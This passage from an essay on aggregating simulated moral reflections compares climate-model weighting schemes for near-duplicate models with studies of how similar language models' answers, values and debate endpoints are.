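Climate scientists have already had to decide how much near-duplicates should count. Research centres around the world build computer models of the climate, and projections often combine several dozen of them. The usual method gives every model one vote, although many of the models share ideas or even large parts of their code. Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, proposed replacing this "model democracy" with weights. The weight of model i, before rescaling so that all the weights sum to 1, is

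w(i) = exp(−D(i)² / σ_D²) / (1 + Σ exp(−S(i, j)² / σ_S²)), summed over all other models j

D(i) is the distance between the model's output and observations of the real climate, and S(i, j) is the distance between the outputs of models i and j. The constant σ_D sets how quickly the weight falls with poor performance, and σ_S sets how close two models must be to count as similar. The numerator is larger for more accurate models. The denominator, a model's "effective repetition", is about 1 if no other model is nearby, which leaves the weight almost unchanged. If two models are identical, it is 2 for both, so each gets half the weight. Repeated simulations with one model, started from slightly different conditions, also count as duplicates of each other.

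Knutti and colleagues tested the scheme on September Arctic sea ice under a scenario with moderate greenhouse gas emissions. With equal weights, the range of projections for 2100 was too wide to be conclusive. With the scheme's weights, the spread was much narrower and the ice declined faster, to nearly ice-free conditions by 2100, with a very likely range from zero to about 4 million square kilometres. The weighted projections also had up to 2°C more warming over the central Arctic.

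Most of this improvement seems to come from the numerator. Some models have almost no sea ice today, and others have more in 2100 than there is now, so the scheme mainly discounts models that are clearly wrong. The results depended little on how strongly the scheme penalized similarity. The scheme is therefore a precedent for dividing weight among near-duplicates, but weak evidence that doing so improves projections.

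At least on Carlsmith's view, one would have to drop the numerator for endpoints, because there are no observations of the correct values to compare them with, but one can apply the denominator directly. With the distances assumed earlier for the five endpoints, the A side gets 33 per cent of the weight if σ_S is 0.1, 46 per cent if it is 0.5, and 59 per cent if it is 2.

To help set the constants for weighting climate models, Knutti and colleagues treated each model in turn as the truth and checked how often the weighted projections of the others contained it. Their target of about 90 per cent required a σ_D of at least 0.37. But duplicates made the test too easy, because a model's near-copy predicts it well. With only one model per institution, the test suggested 0.57 instead, which would make the uncertainty ranges about 20 per cent wider. A similar test on endpoints would favour whoever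 had repeated their runs most often.

They also mention that two independent models may become similar because both have become more accurate, and the formula might then penalize them unfairly. The corresponding case here is people who come to agree. They thought the concern was less serious in their data because the models were far from the observations compared with the distance between duplicates. There is no guarantee that the same is true of people's values.

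Other climate researchers look at where models come from. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) started with 216 simulations from 37 models and kept at most one model from each research centre. It also left out two Norwegian models because they were closely related to another centre's model. Tracing origins can therefore show that models from different centres are related, or that two models with similar results are not. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) describes a single centre offering several versions of a model at different resolutions, much as a moral view with an adjustable number can have several versions. It adds that we should expect models to agree where the physics is well understood, so agreement alone doesn't show that models are copies.

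Unequal numbers of simulations are also common. According to *ClimateSet* (2023), a data set for machine learning, one climate model had up to 97 simulations while others had only one. Training on all of them without weights would heavily favour the models with many simulations. Rosa's 60 runs have the same effect, and dividing one share among all of a model's simulations corrects it in the same way.

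### When language models carry out the runs

Nobody can reflect for a thousand years, so someone who wanted many runs might have language models simulate the reflection. The strength of the evidence from a frequent endpoint would then depend on how much the models differ from each other and how much each model's results vary across runs.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied this for open-ended requests such as "Write a metaphor about time". They had 25 models answer each of 100 requests 50 times and compared the answers using *embeddings*, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with related content get similar lists. A similarity of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 for 79 per cent of the requests. Between two different models, the average was 0.71 to 0.82. The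 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one model if the models were completely distinct.

These numbers need a baseline, because two answers to the same request will share a topic and a style even if they make different points. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the responses of 43 of the models and found that pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with the 61 per cent of pairs that Jiang and colleagues reported for one sampling method. So answering the same question accounts for part of the measured convergence, but not all of it.

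Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. The results show how much the choice of a counting rule can matter:

- A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers, so it would dominate if every answer counted.
- There were 37 different comparisons, so the river would have less than 3 per cent of the weight if each comparison counted once.
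- Some answers listed several metaphors. The 617 answers that committed to one contained only 11 comparisons, which would raise the river's share to 9 per cent.

Grouping the answers by similarity doesn't settle how many ideas they contain, because the number of groups depends on the clustering method. For 2,150 answers from Jiang and colleagues' models, one method produced 42 or 44 groups, depending on a setting, while two others produced five and four.

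None of this shows whether people would have been more varied, and they may not have been, since a river is a very old metaphor for time. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave 102 people and 22 models standard creativity tests, such as thinking of unusual uses for a fork. The models' answers were much more similar to each other than the people's were, even when the comparison included only one model from each family and accounted for differences in how people and models structure their answers.

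Whether models are becoming more alike depends on the measure. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, report that embeddings show a significant loss of diversity over three years of releases. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 15 models from five families, released between 2024 and 2026, on 25 measures. The distance between different models fell by 10 per cent when they measured it by embeddings, but rose by 9.6 per cent when they matched answers sentence by sentence. On 90 pairs of answers, the sentence measure agreed better with human judgements of meaning (a correlation of 0.61, against 0.42).

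Qiu and colleagues found a clearer trend within models. The distance between a model's own answers changed significantly on 22 measures, and on 17 of those the answers became more alike. If a model repeats itself more, more of its runs will reach the same endpoint, which will look like robustness to anyone who counts runs.

Metaphors are only a rough guide to values. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 3,000 dilemmas taken from Reddit, had them choose between actions that expressed different values, such as security or benevolence, and calculated how often each model chose each of ten values. These profiles correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models, American or Chinese. Among 47 people, the correlations between pairs ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of this difference is noise, since each person answered only about a hundred questions and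 most models answered 15,000. The researchers also fixed the choices in advance, and models that pick the same listed action might still reach different endpoints after reflection.

The models' average profile also correlated at 0.99 with the people's average. A model may therefore reproduce what people value on average but lose the differences between them, which running separate extrapolations is meant to preserve. Similarly, Russo (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, found that across 1,618 real dilemmas, models matched human judgements only when people largely agreed, and the models' written reasons drew on a narrower set of values than people's did.

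Models do differ on broader questions. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) asked eight models about 119 positions on matters such as human nature and the source of morality. The models agreed on about half and differed on others, such as collectivism, which only two endorsed. Lopez-Sola and colleagues don't treat the models as independent draws, because the models share training data and methods. They also compared Llama 3.1 70B before and after the training that turns a model into an assistant. The earlier version rated the world about as good, safe and alive as people do, and the later version rated it significantly lower on all three. A developer's training choices could therefore change an endpoint even if the person whose reflection the model simulates stays the same.

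In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) come closest to testing endpoints directly. They had two copies of a model debate each of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, then recorded where the final answers lay in an embedding space after removing the effect of the topic. For every model, the distance to the nearest other model's endpoints was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread of its own. When they repeated some debates with three random seeds, the endpoints fell in similar regions. The embeddings capture style as well as opinion, so different regions don't necessarily reflect different values.

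If the same happens with simulated reflection, a hundred runs of one model with different seeds mostly show where that model tends to end up. Pairing different models doesn't simply average out their tendencies. In Ko and Geiping's mixed debates, Claude Haiku pulled other models towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

Suppose one model simulates the reflection of forty people and all forty endpoints are the same. Each person has one vote, as they should, but the agreement may come from the model. Running each person's reflection on several models from different developers helps check this. If endpoints differ between people but each person's endpoint stays the same across models, that is some evidence that the endpoints reflect the people's values, though models with shared training data provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent models would. If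 Rosa, Imran and Kate all end at A on one model and all end at B on another, the runs provide very little evidence about any of their values.
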